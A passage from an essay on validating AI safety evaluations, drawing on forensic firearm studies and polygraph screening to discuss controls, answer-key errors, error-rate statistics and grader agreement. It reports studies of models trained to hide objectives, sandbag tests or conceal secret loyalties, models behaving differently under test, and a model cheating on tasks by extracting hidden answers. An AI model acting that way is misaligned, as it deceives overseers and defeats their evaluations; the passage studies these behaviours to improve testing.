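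In the FBI study, examiners called about 65% of the non-matching bullet comparisons inconclusive, but only about 20% of the matching ones. If poor marks were the only reason, we would expect the two shares to be closer. Monson and colleagues reply that it is harder to be sure two similar things are different than to recognise a match, and that 7% of the examiners worked in laboratories that did not allow exclusions based on fine marks. Whatever the reason, examiners correctly excluded the gun in only about a third of the non-matching comparisons, so an examination could often fail to clear an innocent gun owner.

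In *Inconclusive decisions and error rates in forensic science*, Swofford, Lund and colleagues at NIST (2024) describe a method that answers "inconclusive" every time. It is useless, even though it has no false positives or false negatives. They recommend reporting how often examiners give each of the three answers (match, non-match or inconclusive), separately for matching and non-matching pairs. Readers can use these six numbers to calculate any of the disputed rates, but can't work backwards from an error rate.

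This is the best solution for a published study, though it doesn't settle whether the inconclusive answers come from the examiners or from the pairs they compare. Luby and Kadane (2025), in *A Variance Decomposition Approach to Inconclusives in Forensic Black Box Studies*, use each study's own data to decide this instead of applying one rule to all studies. If nearly every examiner calls the same pair inconclusive, the pair probably contains too little information. If examiners disagree about it, the difference is at least partly due to the examiners.

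AI evaluators have to decide how to count replies that are garbled, cut off or too vague to help anyone, and they often do so without noticing. Counting these replies as refusals gives a lower rate of harmful answers than leaving them out. Readers won't know which was done unless the report gives separate totals for harmful answers, refusals and unusable replies.

### Positive controls for AI evaluations

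Evaluators can check a method against a positive control, a case that certainly has the property the method should detect. Researchers who need a bullet from a known gun can fire the gun themselves, but an AI model known to be dangerous is harder to find. Evaluators therefore have to make one by training a model to have a particular fault, then see whether the method finds it.

Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere tried this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025). AI developers often use a reward model, a second program that scores a language model's answers during training. The researchers trained a language model to get high scores from reward models by exploiting their supposed flaws, such as scoring recipes higher if they contain chocolate, and to hide this aim. Four teams then had three days to look for anything worrying in the model,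 without knowing what the researchers had trained it to do.

Four teams examined a model with a hidden objective. The three that could study the model's internal workings and training data found the objective, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not. Outside evaluators often have no more access than the fourth team. However, four teams is a very small sample, and because they all examined the same model, the exercise could not measure how often they would have reported a hidden objective in a model that had none.

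*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) also included harmless models. A model might sandbag, or deliberately do badly on a test, to hide a dangerous skill. One group of researchers prepared five models and trained some of them to underperform under certain conditions. Another group could not reliably identify which ones were sandbagging. Tests that relied only on the models' answers failed because the sandbaggers convincingly imitated a weaker model.

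Further training worked better. After training on a single correct solution, the sandbagging models consistently returned to their full performance. But the same training sometimes improved the harmless models too, so an auditor who treated any improvement as proof of sandbagging would have wrongly flagged some of them. If the test had not included harmless models, the technique would have looked much better than it was.

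A positive control can also check a test of skill. If nobody has ever completed a hacking task, a model may fail it only because the task is broken. An evaluator can ask a human expert to complete the task, or give the scoring program a correct solution and check that the program accepts it.

### Negative controls

A negative control is a case known to lack the property being measured. For a test of skill, the simplest negative control is an agent that does nothing, which should score zero.

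*Measurement Without Validity* reports a review of ten popular agent benchmarks. In one of them, a test of airline customer service, agents that did nothing passed 38% of the tasks. The score depends largely on whether the booking records end up as they should. In some tasks, the customer asks for something the airline's rules forbid, so the records should stay unchanged. An agent that does nothing therefore gets the same mark as one that refuses for the right reason.

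A real agent that scored 40% on these tasks would barely have done better than one that did nothing, but a reader who assumed that doing nothing would score zero might be fairly impressed. The tasks are reasonable, since a good agent should sometimes leave the records alone. But the scoring should also check what the agent told the customer, and the published results should include the do-nothing score.

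The same review found flawed tasks in seven of the ten benchmarks, flawed scoring in seven, and reporting gaps in all ten. Language models acting as graders sometimes made arithmetic mistakes. The reviewers chose popular benchmarks, so their figures may not apply to less well-known ones, though popular benchmarks have at least had many users who could have noticed the problems.

Testing an agent that does nothing takes almost no effort, so evaluators have little reason to leave it out. They can also test an agent that answers at random, or give the grader blank and nonsensical replies. In an audit for hidden faults, the equivalent is a model with no planted fault, as in the sandbagging study.

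### Auditing the answer key

A validation study depends on having the right answers. In firearms studies, researchers who fire the guns themselves can be fairly sure which bullet came from which gun, but benchmark developers usually have to write their own answer keys, and they make mistakes.

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects. A model writes a fix for each problem, and automatic tests check whether it works. OpenAI released the set in 2024, after software developers had screened the problems for errors. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed to solve. At least 59.4% of them had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions, according to The Decoder's article *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*.

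OpenAI deliberately chose problems that models found difficult, so the 59.4% rate can't be assumed to apply to the whole benchmark. But 59.4% of 138 is 82 problems, so at least 16% of the benchmark's 500 problems have flawed tests. An audit of failures is also better at finding tests that are too strict than tests that are too lenient, because when a test accepts a wrong solution, the problem looks solved and nobody has a reason to check it.

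OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. Memorisation and faulty tests can each make the other harder to detect. A model that has memorised the expected solution may pass a faulty test that rejects other correct solutions, and so outscore a model that programs better.

FrontierMath also had errors in its answers. Epoch AI, a research organisation, built this benchmark from very difficult mathematics problems, many of which would take a specialist hours or days. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (June 2026) presents a corrected version that addressed errors in 42% of all the problems. The hardest part of the benchmark went from 50 problems to 43. Mathematicians had written and reviewed the original problems, so expert writing and review do not guarantee a correct answer key.

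Errors in an answer key often make a model look less capable than it is, which can be dangerous in a safety test. Suppose a test measures whether a model can plan an attack on a computer network, and a third of the answers in the key are wrong. A highly capable model may then score badly, and its developer may conclude that it needs no special safeguards.

When several strong models independently give the same "wrong" answer, evaluators should check the key for an error. They should not change the key because of the agreement alone, since models from different companies may share a misconception. A second expert who has not seen the key can also solve a random sample of the problems, including ones that models pass.

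### Whether planted faults resemble natural ones

The most serious concern about all these studies is that the known cases may not resemble the unknown ones. PCAST quoted the president of a leading seller of proficiency tests to forensic laboratories as saying that "easy tests are favored by the community". Examiners who do well on clean, complete samples may still do badly on the fragments that police find at crime scenes.

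Test cases can also be harder than ordinary ones. Monson and colleagues deliberately chose pistols and steel ammunition that leave poor marks, and they suggest that their error rates may be an upper limit for ordinary casework. The poor marks make that plausible, but the examiners were also unusual. Of 256 who expressed interest, 173 took part, and they volunteered for a great deal of extra work and knew they were in a study. *Methodological Problems in Every Black-Box Study of Forensic Firearm Comparisons* (2024) found problems with the design or statistics of every such study it reviewed. Examiners may also skip some items, and if they tend to skip the hard ones, the error rate will look too low. *Hierarchical Bayesian non-response models for error rates in forensic black-box studies* offers statistical methods for handling missing answers.

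In AI research, planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones. Researchers usually add a fault in a short extra stage of training that targets one behaviour. A fault that develops during months of ordinary training might be weaker, or more closely tied to useful behaviour, and nobody would have a description of it to check the method's results against.

The way researchers plant a fault affects how easily it is detected. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as secret loyalty to a country. An automated investigator found these behaviours more easily when the researchers had taught them through invented documents than through examples of the behaviour. Training the models more heavily not to confess made the behaviours even harder to find. A detection rate measured on planted faults therefore may not hold for faults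 nobody planted.

A model may also behave differently if it recognises the test, as the Houston examiners seem to have done with their mock cases. Training a fault into a model does not solve this problem unless the fault includes hiding during tests, as in the sandbagging study.

A failed positive control is more informative than a successful one. If a test misses an obvious planted fault, there is little reason to trust it to find a subtle one, while finding the planted fault shows only that the test can find faults of that type and strength. PCAST made the same point about forensic studies, writing that a method has been shown to be valid only within the bounds set by the test problems.

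Evaluators can widen those bounds by planting many different faults, having people other than the test's designers plant them, and gradually weakening each fault until the test no longer detects it. They can also use faults that arose naturally and were discovered by other means. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because it flattered users excessively. A developer that keeps its own faulty versions can check whether a new test would have caught them. Such cases are few and biased towards faults that users notice.

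### The controls missing from the 520 requests

The developer's test has no positive control. The developer could add one by training several copies of its model to help with fraud in different circumstances. One copy might help whenever the request is polite, another only when the request is part of a story, and a third only after the user has asked several times. If each of the 520 requests is a single blunt message, all three copies may well pass the test, which would be direct evidence of false negatives.

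The test has no negative control either. A program that returned 520 blank replies would get a perfect score, at least with the scoring script that counts empty replies as refusals. Such a program wouldn't help criminals, but the developer couldn't tell from the score whether the model had refused or the connection had failed. Adding harmless requests, such as a question about how banks detect phishing, would distinguish the two. The developer should also run a model known to refuse properly, to measure how often the script misclassifies polite refusals as help.

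Nobody has checked the scoring. Two people could each read a random sample of replies, without knowing which model wrote them, and compare their judgements with the script's scores. The developer should let them answer "unclear" and report how often they do. They could also read the 520 requests, because some may not be harmful, and refusing a harmless request does not measure safety.

These checks would cost far less than training the original model. However, the developer would need to store the deliberately faulty copies securely, because criminals could use a model trained to help with fraud.

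## Calculating error rates and what a result can prove

A validation study can measure how often a test misses faulty models and how often it flags sound ones. When the test flags a model, the developer wants to know how likely that model is to be faulty, which also depends on the base rate of faulty models.

### What an alarm means

Suppose a detector for hidden faults catches 90% of faulty models and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones, and one model in 100 is faulty. Among 10,000 models, 100 are faulty, and the detector flags 90 of them. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 sound models, so only 90 of its 585 alarms, or about 15%, are true.

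We can write the same calculation as a formula, known as Bayes' theorem. If *b* is the base rate, *s* the share of faulty models that the detector catches and *f* its false positive rate, then:

P(faulty | alarm) = *sb* / [*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*)] = 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.0495) ≈ 0.15

A detector can catch 90% of faulty models even if only 15% of its alarms come from faulty models. People often confuse these two figures and assume that a 90% catch rate means 90% of alarms are correct.

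The likelihood ratio gives the same answer more quickly. An alarm is 0.90/0.05 = 18 times as probable from a faulty model as from a sound one. Before the test, the odds that the model was faulty were 1 to 99, so after an alarm they are 18 to 99, a probability of about 15%. That is high enough to justify investigating the model but too low to justify scrapping it.

If the error rates stay the same, the base rate makes an enormous difference:

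| Faulty models | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% |
| 1 in 100 | 15% |
| 1 in 10 | 67% |
| 1 in 2 | 95% |

When faults are rare, reducing false alarms raises the share of alarms that are correct more than catching the last few faulty models does. If the detector caught every faulty model, that share would rise only from 15% to 17%. If it flagged 1% of sound models instead of 5%, the share would rise to 48%. Keeping the original detector and counting only models also flagged by a second test with the same error rates would raise the share to 77%, but only if the two tests made their mistakes independently.

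A pass is more informative in this example. Of the 9,415 models that pass, ten are faulty, or about one in 940.

Nobody knows the base rate of hidden faults in AI models, but a developer can repeat the calculation for several plausible rates and see whether its decision would change.

### Polygraph screening

US security agencies have faced this problem for decades. A polygraph records heart rate and other bodily responses while a person answers questions, and an examiner infers from the charts whether the person is lying. The Department of Energy, which oversees the country's nuclear weapons laboratories, used polygraphs to look for spies among its employees and commissioned a scientific review of the practice.

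The result was the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003). It includes a calculation for 10,000 imaginary employees, ten of whom are spies. The council assumed an accuracy index of 0.90, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and thought real polygraph screening would do worse. It then compared two thresholds for failing the test:

| Threshold | Spies who fail | Spies who pass | Others who fail | Others who pass |
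|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set to catch most spies | 8 | 2 | 1,598 | 8,392 |
| Set to limit false alarms | 2 | 8 | 39 | 9,951 |

With the more sensitive threshold, about 200 loyal employees fail for every spy caught. With the other threshold, investigators have only 41 people to look into, but eight spies keep their jobs with a passed test on their record. This second threshold classifies more than 99.5% of employees correctly, but passing everyone would classify 99.9% correctly.

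The same test would look much better in a criminal investigation. The National Research Council calculated that if half of 10,000 suspects were guilty, between 83% and 98% of those who failed would be guilty, depending on the threshold. In its calculations, the base rate mattered more than the test's accuracy or the threshold.

The council estimated the polygraph's accuracy from 57 studies, all about specific incidents, mostly mock crimes, where it is clear what counts as a lie. Screening questions, such as whether an employee has ever revealed classified information to an unauthorised person, are vaguer, and real spies may train to beat the test. The council concluded that the polygraph's accuracy was "insufficient to justify reliance on its use in employee security screening".

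The council thought polygraphs probably do deter spies and get people to confess to some extent, but that this effect depends on people believing in the test, whether or not it is accurate. Too much belief could also lead agencies to relax their other precautions. Doctors often screen patients with an imperfect test because they can follow it with a better one, but no such follow-up test existed for the polygraph. If agencies used polygraph screening at all, the council wanted a failed test to lead only to a detailed investigation.

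Agencies still use the polygraph. After the report, the Department of Energy first proposed keeping its programme unchanged, and most public comments were critical. The department's *Counterintelligence Evaluation Regulations* (2006) then ended general polygraph screening of people when there was no specific cause to test them. The department could still use polygraphs in several situations, including specific incidents and signs of suspicious foreign ties, and could test employees chosen at random. It could not punish anyone or deny them access because of a polygraph result alone. Some critics wanted to drop the polygraph entirely, but the department replied that Congress had ordered it to have a polygraph programme.

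The Code of Federal Regulations still allowed these tests in August 2026. Random selection reduces the number of people tested, but it doesn't make a failed test stronger evidence of spying, because randomly chosen employees are no more likely to be spies than their colleagues. The department's better argument for random selection is deterrence, since employees cannot predict when they will be tested.

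Other agencies rely on polygraphs more heavily. In a Hindustan Times opinion piece, *The Pentagon is using polygraphs to hunt leakers* (2026), a former CIA officer says that polygraphs are central to security clearances in many agencies and that an examiner's suspicion can stall an application. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported a draft Pentagon plan for random polygraphs at its headquarters.

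In August 2026, investigators gave polygraphs to about 50 people on the military's Joint Staff while looking for the source of press leaks. Polygraphs have the strongest scientific support when used to investigate specific events, as they were here. But if only one of the 50 was a leaker, the base rate was about 2%, well below the 10% or more that the council considered typical of such investigations.

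### The rule of three

The developer's 520 requests produced no harmful answers, but the model's true harm rate may be above zero. If the model gives a harmful answer to a share *p* of such requests, and the answers are independent, the chance of seeing no harmful answers in 520 requests is (1 − *p*)⁵²⁰. For a harm rate of 1 in 100, this is about 0.5%, so the developer can be fairly confident that the true rate is lower. For a rate of 1 in 1,000, it is 59%, so we would expect to see no harmful answers.

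To find an upper bound, statisticians look for the harm rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. This is the rule of three, which Hanley and Lippman-Hand set out in 1983. For 520 refusals, the bound is 3/520, or about 0.58%. The exact formula gives 0.57%, or roughly 1 in 174.

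The 95% upper bound of 0.57% means that a model with a higher rate would have given at least one harmful answer in at least 95% of such tests. It does not mean there is a 95% chance that the true rate is below 0.57%. The bound still allows for about 5,700 harmful answers per million requests of this kind.

The developer's narrower claim was that fewer than 1 in 100 conversations would give usable help to someone who tried for up to an hour. The bound of 0.57% is below 1%, but it applies to single requests, so it does not establish the claim. To use the rule of three properly, the developer would need 299 independent conversations in which someone tried for up to an hour and got no usable help, or 473 if it planned to allow for one that did give usable help. A company that trains language models could afford either number.

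### How far a clean result should change our minds

A developer may also want to know how strongly a clean result favours one hypothesis over another. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates this with a likelihood ratio. Let *p*ᵤ be the harm rate of an unsafe model and *p*ₛ the rate of an acceptable one. After *n* requests with no harmful answers, the ratio is:

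Λ = [(1 − *p*ᵤ) / (1 − *p*ₛ)]ⁿ

A ratio of 1 means the result provides no evidence either way, and a ratio close to 0 is strong evidence that the model is acceptable. Kaur uses the term "evidential ceiling" for the most that a single result can change the odds under a given testing budget. A clean result is the most reassuring one that a fixed list of requests can produce, so Λ limits how much reassurance the list can give.

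Suppose an unsafe model has a harm rate of 0.001 and an acceptable one has half that, 0.0005. The unsafe model is then 0.77 times as likely as the acceptable one to give 520 clean answers. If a developer starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the model is unsafe rather than acceptable, 520 clean answers lower that probability only to 44%. With harm rates of 0.01 and 0.005, the ratio is about 0.07, and the probability falls to 7%.

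The main problem is that 520 requests are too few to expect a harmful answer even from the unsafe model. The closeness of the two rates, 0.001 and 0.0005, matters less, because replacing the acceptable model with one that never gives a harmful answer only improves the ratio to 0.59.

Kaur also compares a clean result with a single harmful answer, and finds that the clean result is stronger evidence when the unsafe model's harm rate is above about 0.0013. This is correct but easy to misread, because a single harmful answer can also favour the acceptable model. If the unsafe model's harm rate is 0.01 and the acceptable model's is 0.005, one harmful answer in 520 favours the acceptable model, because we would expect about five harmful answers from the unsafe model and two or three from the acceptable one.

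This comparison is only about how often the model causes harm. Evaluators can prove that the model is capable of giving a harmful answer by reproducing it, but they can't rule out that capability with any number of refusals. When a single answer, such as a workable recipe for a weapon, could do great damage, the developer should care more about whether the model can give it than about how often it does.

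### How many requests a rare harm requires

Kaur's formula can also tell a developer how many requests it needs before it runs the test. Let τ be the largest likelihood ratio it would accept from a clean result, so that τ = 0.1 means the result must cut the odds of an unsafe model by a factor of ten. Then:

*n* ≥ ln τ / ln[(1 − *p*ᵤ) / (1 − *p*ₛ)] ≈ −ln τ / (*p*ᵤ − *p*ₛ)

If an acceptable model causes harm half as often as an unsafe one, the developer needs this many clean answers:

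| Harm rate of an unsafe model | To halve the odds | To cut them by 10 | To cut them by 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |

Testing for a harm that is ten times rarer requires about ten times as many requests. If the developer can run at most 100,000, a clean result cannot even halve the odds for harm rates below about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur argues that evaluators should stop making longer lists of requests for such harms and use other kinds of evidence. She does not claim that help with biological weapons, for example, is that rare, since nobody has good figures.

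The choice of τ depends on *L*, how many times worse it is to release an unsafe model than to delay a release unnecessarily, and *O*, the odds before the test that the model is unsafe. The formula is τ = 1/(*L* × *O*). A regulator who thinks an unsafe release is 100 times worse than an unnecessary delay, and who starts with even odds, needs τ = 0.01. With starting odds of 1 to 99, the same regulator would need only τ = 0.99, and a very short test would be enough. Anyone using this formula should defend their starting odds, because an optimistic developer could use low odds to avoid most of the testing.

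Showing that a new model is safer than the old one can take far more data than putting an upper bound on one model's harm rate, even though "safer" may be easier to define than "safe". To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%, a developer would need to give each model about 3,700 requests. With 520 requests each, the chance is about 23%.

### Discrimination and attack success

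Red teams often report their attack success rate, the share of attempts that got the model to do something harmful. A high rate on unsafe models is useful only if the same attacks usually fail on acceptable models.

Suppose a red team's campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails against a new model, the likelihood ratio for unsafe versus acceptable is 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11. Kaur calculates that a fixed list would need about 4,400 clean answers to provide this much evidence when the harm rate is 0.001 for unsafe models and 0.0005 for acceptable ones.

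Another team might also succeed against 90% of unsafe models, but against 85% of acceptable ones, perhaps because it counts mildly rude answers as successes. A failure by this team gives a ratio of 0.1/0.15, or 0.67. Five independent failures by this team would provide slightly less evidence than one failure by the other team. If both rates were 90%, a failure would provide no evidence either way.

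These figures are invented, but the same reasoning applies to any detector, since the two success rates are the share of unsafe models it catches and its false positive rate. Evaluators need positive controls to estimate the first and models known to be acceptable to estimate the second. Kaur reports that developers often build suitable positive controls but almost never publish how often their procedure succeeds on them.

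She also warns against counting every message in a red-team campaign as a separate trial. An attacker who sends 100 messages, adapting each one to the last reply, has completed one trial. A second trial requires restarting the procedure from scratch with another attacker or a new random seed.

### What the formulas assume

Kaur's paper is a preprint from July 2026. She acknowledges that its mathematics is elementary, and anyone can check the figures above with a calculator. Whether the figures apply to a real test depends on several assumptions.

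The rule of three assumes that the trials are independent. Benchmarks often include many versions of the same request, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. Survey statisticians adjust for this by dividing the number of requests by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the average number of versions of each request and ρ measures how similar the answers to those versions are. If the 520 requests came in groups of ten and ρ were 0.1, they would count as about 274 independent requests, and the upper bound would be about 1.1% instead of 0.57%. The correction is rough, and the developer could not estimate ρ from its own results because the model refused every request, leaving no variation to analyse.

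A report should also specify what it counts as a trial. Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 reported that four of 328 prompts led to an answer judged more harmful than a standard refusal. But Anthropic had sampled five answers to each prompt, or 1,640 in total, and did not report how many of them met that description. Readers could estimate the share of prompts that produced at least one such answer, but not the share of all answers that were harmful, which is closer to what users experience.

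The test requests must also resemble the ones that people will send. Kaur compared 9,089 real user queries with the requests in two benchmarks, HarmBench and AdvBench, a public list of 520 harmful requests. The benchmark requests were more than three times as similar to one another as they were to the real queries. This is expected, since most users are not trying to cause harm, and Kaur could not find a large public collection of real attackers' requests to use instead. Regardless of similarity, a model's refusal of all 520 AdvBench requests sets no upper limit on harm from kinds of request that the list leaves out.

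The formulas also require a fixed scoring rule, because the harm rate depends on what counts as harm. A stricter rule that counts partial help would produce more failures, so a developer could estimate their rate usefully with a shorter test, but the result would not directly measure serious harm. Scoring mistakes also weaken the bound. If the script misses 30% of harmful answers, a clean result allows a true rate of up to about 0.82% instead of 0.57%.

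Finally, the model must behave the same way in tests as in use. If it detects the test and refuses every request until the test is over, increasing the number of refusals from 520 to a million provides no further evidence that it will refuse in use.

### Error rates under other conditions

Even well-measured error rates may change when people use a method elsewhere. An AI watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that a detector can look for in a text, created by slightly favouring certain words. Tamim and Khan (2026), in *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness*, tested three watermarking methods: KGW, Unigram and an open-source version of Google's SynthID-Text. They generated 30 watermarked texts with each method, and the detectors missed 70%, 83% and 80% of them, respectively. On reworded human texts, the KGW and Unigram detectors raised no false alarms in 237 checks each, while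 SynthID's raised ten in 184, or 5.4%.

These numbers are not good estimates of how the methods perform in general. The texts were only 50 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), and such a short passage gives little evidence to a detector that looks for a statistical pattern. SynthID's 80% miss rate also depends on counting inconclusive answers as misses. The detector classed all 24 missed texts as "uncertain" and was right about the other six.

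Tamim and Khan then had a small language model reword the texts. The detectors no longer found the watermark in 100 of 100 rewordings for KGW, 41 of 41 for Unigram and 58 of 59 for SynthID. But many of these were rewordings of the same texts, and Unigram's detector had found the watermark in only five texts before rewording. The upper bound on the share of Unigram watermarks that survive rewording would be about 7% if the 41 rewordings were independent, but it is about 45% if we count each text as one trial.

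A study that Tamim and Khan cite gives better evidence that the error rates change. Liang and colleagues (2025) found that SynthID's detector recognised 99.8% of unaltered watermarked texts, but only 49.8% after moderate rewording. Under one type of attack, KGW's detector recognised 85.8% of texts from one language model and 33.4% from another. So an expert who quoted a single error rate for either method would mislead a court unless they also described the texts, the language model and any rewording.

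The detector for hidden faults could have the same problem. Suppose researchers measured its 90% catch rate on faults they had planted, but it catches only 30% of the faults that arise in ordinary training. If its false positive rate stays at 5% and one model in 100 is faulty, about 6% of its alarms are correct, and it misses 70 of every 100 faulty models.

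## Checking that the method was properly applied

The error rates from a validation study apply to a new result only if the team that produced the result used the method as the researchers did in the study. US judges check this separately under Rule 702. An AI evaluation involves dozens of small decisions about settings, software and scoring, and one bad decision can make the result worthless.

### What a reviewer looks for

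A reviewer of the developer's 520 refusals would check at least the following:

| What to check | How the test could go wrong |
|---|---|
| Model version | The team tested last month's model, and the developer has trained it further since. |
| Tools and prompting | The test ran without web access, which customers will have. |
| Scoring rule | The script looks for an apology, and some replies apologise and then help. |
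| Graders | Two people disagree about what counts as usable help. |
| Departures from the protocol | Someone repeated the requests that had gone badly. |
| Match with the released product | Business customers can switch off the content filter that the team tested. |

Repeating only the bad runs can hide harmful behavior, though it may look harmless because a model's answers vary and any one of them could be a fluke. Suppose each answer has an independent 2% chance of being harmful. The chance that 520 requests produce no harmful answers is then about 1 in 36,000. If the team repeats every request that drew a harmful answer and keeps only the second reply, the harm rate in its results falls to 2% of 2%, or 0.04%, and the chance of recording no harmful answers rises to 81%.

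Kalkar and colleagues would limit any finding to the model version and setting that the evaluators examined. If the developer updates the model or changes the software around it, evaluators would have to review the finding again. This is easy when the finding comes from a list of requests, which a team can rerun overnight, but much harder when it comes from a red-team exercise that took a month.

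### Agreement between graders

Suppose two people read the same 100 replies and flag those that give usable help with a crime. Each flags five, and they agree on 92 of the 100. That sounds like good agreement until we look at the individual verdicts:

| | Grader B flags | Grader B passes |
|---|---|---|
| **Grader A flags** | 1 | 4 |
| **Grader A passes** | 4 | 91 |

The two graders flagged nine of the replies between them, but both flagged only one of those nine. The harm rate could be 1%, 5% or 9%, depending on whether the developer counts replies that both graders flagged, replies that one particular grader flagged, or replies that either flagged.

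Most of the agreement comes from the harmless replies, and two careless graders would agree on those too. If each grader flagged 5% of replies at random, both would flag a given reply with probability 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, and both would pass it with probability 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025. They would therefore agree 90.5% of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa, a statistic that the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, measures how far the graders improve on this, as a share of the improvement that was possible:

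κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

κ = (0.92 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) ≈ 0.16

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If each grader had flagged 50 replies instead of five and they had still agreed on 92, chance agreement would have been only 50%, and kappa would have been 0.84.

Kappa is unstable when graders flag few replies. If our two graders had flagged one more reply in common, while still flagging five each, kappa would have risen from 0.16 to 0.37. A report should therefore give the four counts in the table as well as kappa.

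Cohen's kappa suits two graders who both read every reply. Fleiss' kappa extends it to larger panels, and Krippendorff's alpha can handle missing ratings and scales with more than two steps. Ordinary kappa, by contrast, would treat a disagreement between 4 and 5 on HELM Safety's five-point scale as seriously as one between 1 and 5.

Even a high kappa doesn't show that the graders are right. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* makes this objection to Anthropic's testing of the model, since the evaluators came largely from the same family of models and may have agreed because they shared assumptions.

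### What papers report about their graders

For *Measurement Without Validity*, William Caban surveyed 55 papers on evaluating AI agents. He counted 26 that gave no chance-corrected statistic for agreement, but his own table lists five more that reported only raw percentages, so the correct count is 31.

Caban picked the papers by hand to illustrate different kinds of failure, and he warns against treating his figures as rates for the whole field. Five of the 55 had no ratings of their own to check. Others scored their tasks with a fixed rule, such as a set of software tests, so there was no agreement between graders to measure. A fixed rule can still make the same mistake every time. For example, a script that looks for the word "Paris" will accept "Paris is not the capital; Madrid is" as a correct answer to a question about France's capital.

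Researchers can check such a script against human graders. In one study that Caban cites, a script that matched strings of text agreed with each of two people at a kappa of about 0.05, while the two people agreed with each other at 0.84. A single language model scored 0.57, but a panel of three models scored only 0.43, so adding graders does not always help.

Caban also estimated that about 80% of the papers used an unsuitable statistic, reported one incompletely or gave none, but this figure is less reliable. He had three language models repeat his classification, and he discloses that the four raters, himself included, agreed well on which statistic each paper reported (alpha of 0.83) but much less on whether the paper had used it correctly (0.55). The second alpha is below his own minimum of 0.67 for exploratory work and the 0.80 he proposes for scores that decide whether to deploy a system.

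These thresholds are conventions, and a team that misses one should not simply look for graders who agree with each other more. Caban cites a study in which three psychiatrists rated language models' replies about mental health and agreed less than they would have by chance (alpha of −0.20). All three were certified, so a lack of qualifications is unlikely to be the problem. Caban's explanation is that nobody had defined precisely enough what they were supposed to rate.

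His paper also offers a model of how errors build up. It gives an evaluation three scores between 0 and 1, for how well the tasks represent the intended skill, how closely simulated users resemble real ones, and how well the grading agrees with an independent standard. The validity of the whole evaluation can then be no higher than the product of the three:

V ≤ V₁ × V₂ × V₃

Multiplying stage scores of 0.70, 0.80 and 0.75 gives a limit of 0.42, although each stage looks acceptable by itself. Caban calls the model a heuristic and says he has not proved it. It assumes the three kinds of failure are independent and multiplies quantities that do not share a unit. He could not calculate the result for any of the five benchmark configurations he examined, because none had a usable score for grading. The model is a good reason to check every stage, but a safety report should not present a figure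 like 0.42 as a measurement.

### Cheating and the length of tasks

METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in a skilled person's working time, that the model can complete half the time. In June 2026, it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and caught it cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same basic software. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated the time horizon in three ways:

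| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although the model's work was the same in each case. METR considered none of the three estimates robust. The middle estimate is so uncertain because leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks. The 270-hour estimate is far beyond what METR's tasks can measure.

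METR normally counts cheating as failure, and a standing rule at least prevents an evaluator from choosing the most convenient number afterwards. The rule makes sense for a claim that the model can do long tasks as instructed, but it could understate the model's ability when the claim is that the model lacks a dangerous skill, because a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly.

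Using the same scoring rule would not be enough to make two evaluations comparable, because METR believes that the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks also affect how often a model cheats. It therefore relied on other evidence, including benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend, to conclude that the model was not significantly more capable than its leading rivals.

### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

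ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on it with one harness (the software that connects a model to its task) and 99.9% with another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, uses the same Standard harness for every company's models. This harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories, using features that the model's developer designed.

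The two headline scores come from different reasoning-effort settings, but that does not explain the gap between them. At "high", Astra scored 54.8% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. At "none", it still scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter.

OpenAI had noticed the problem with an earlier model. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the model could keep its reasoning and condense its history. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize later found a similar gain in its runs with Astra.

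TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Sol was tested with the Standard harness, so the fair comparison was with Astra's 62.7% on that harness. Astra was still far ahead, but much of the apparent gap came from the different harnesses.

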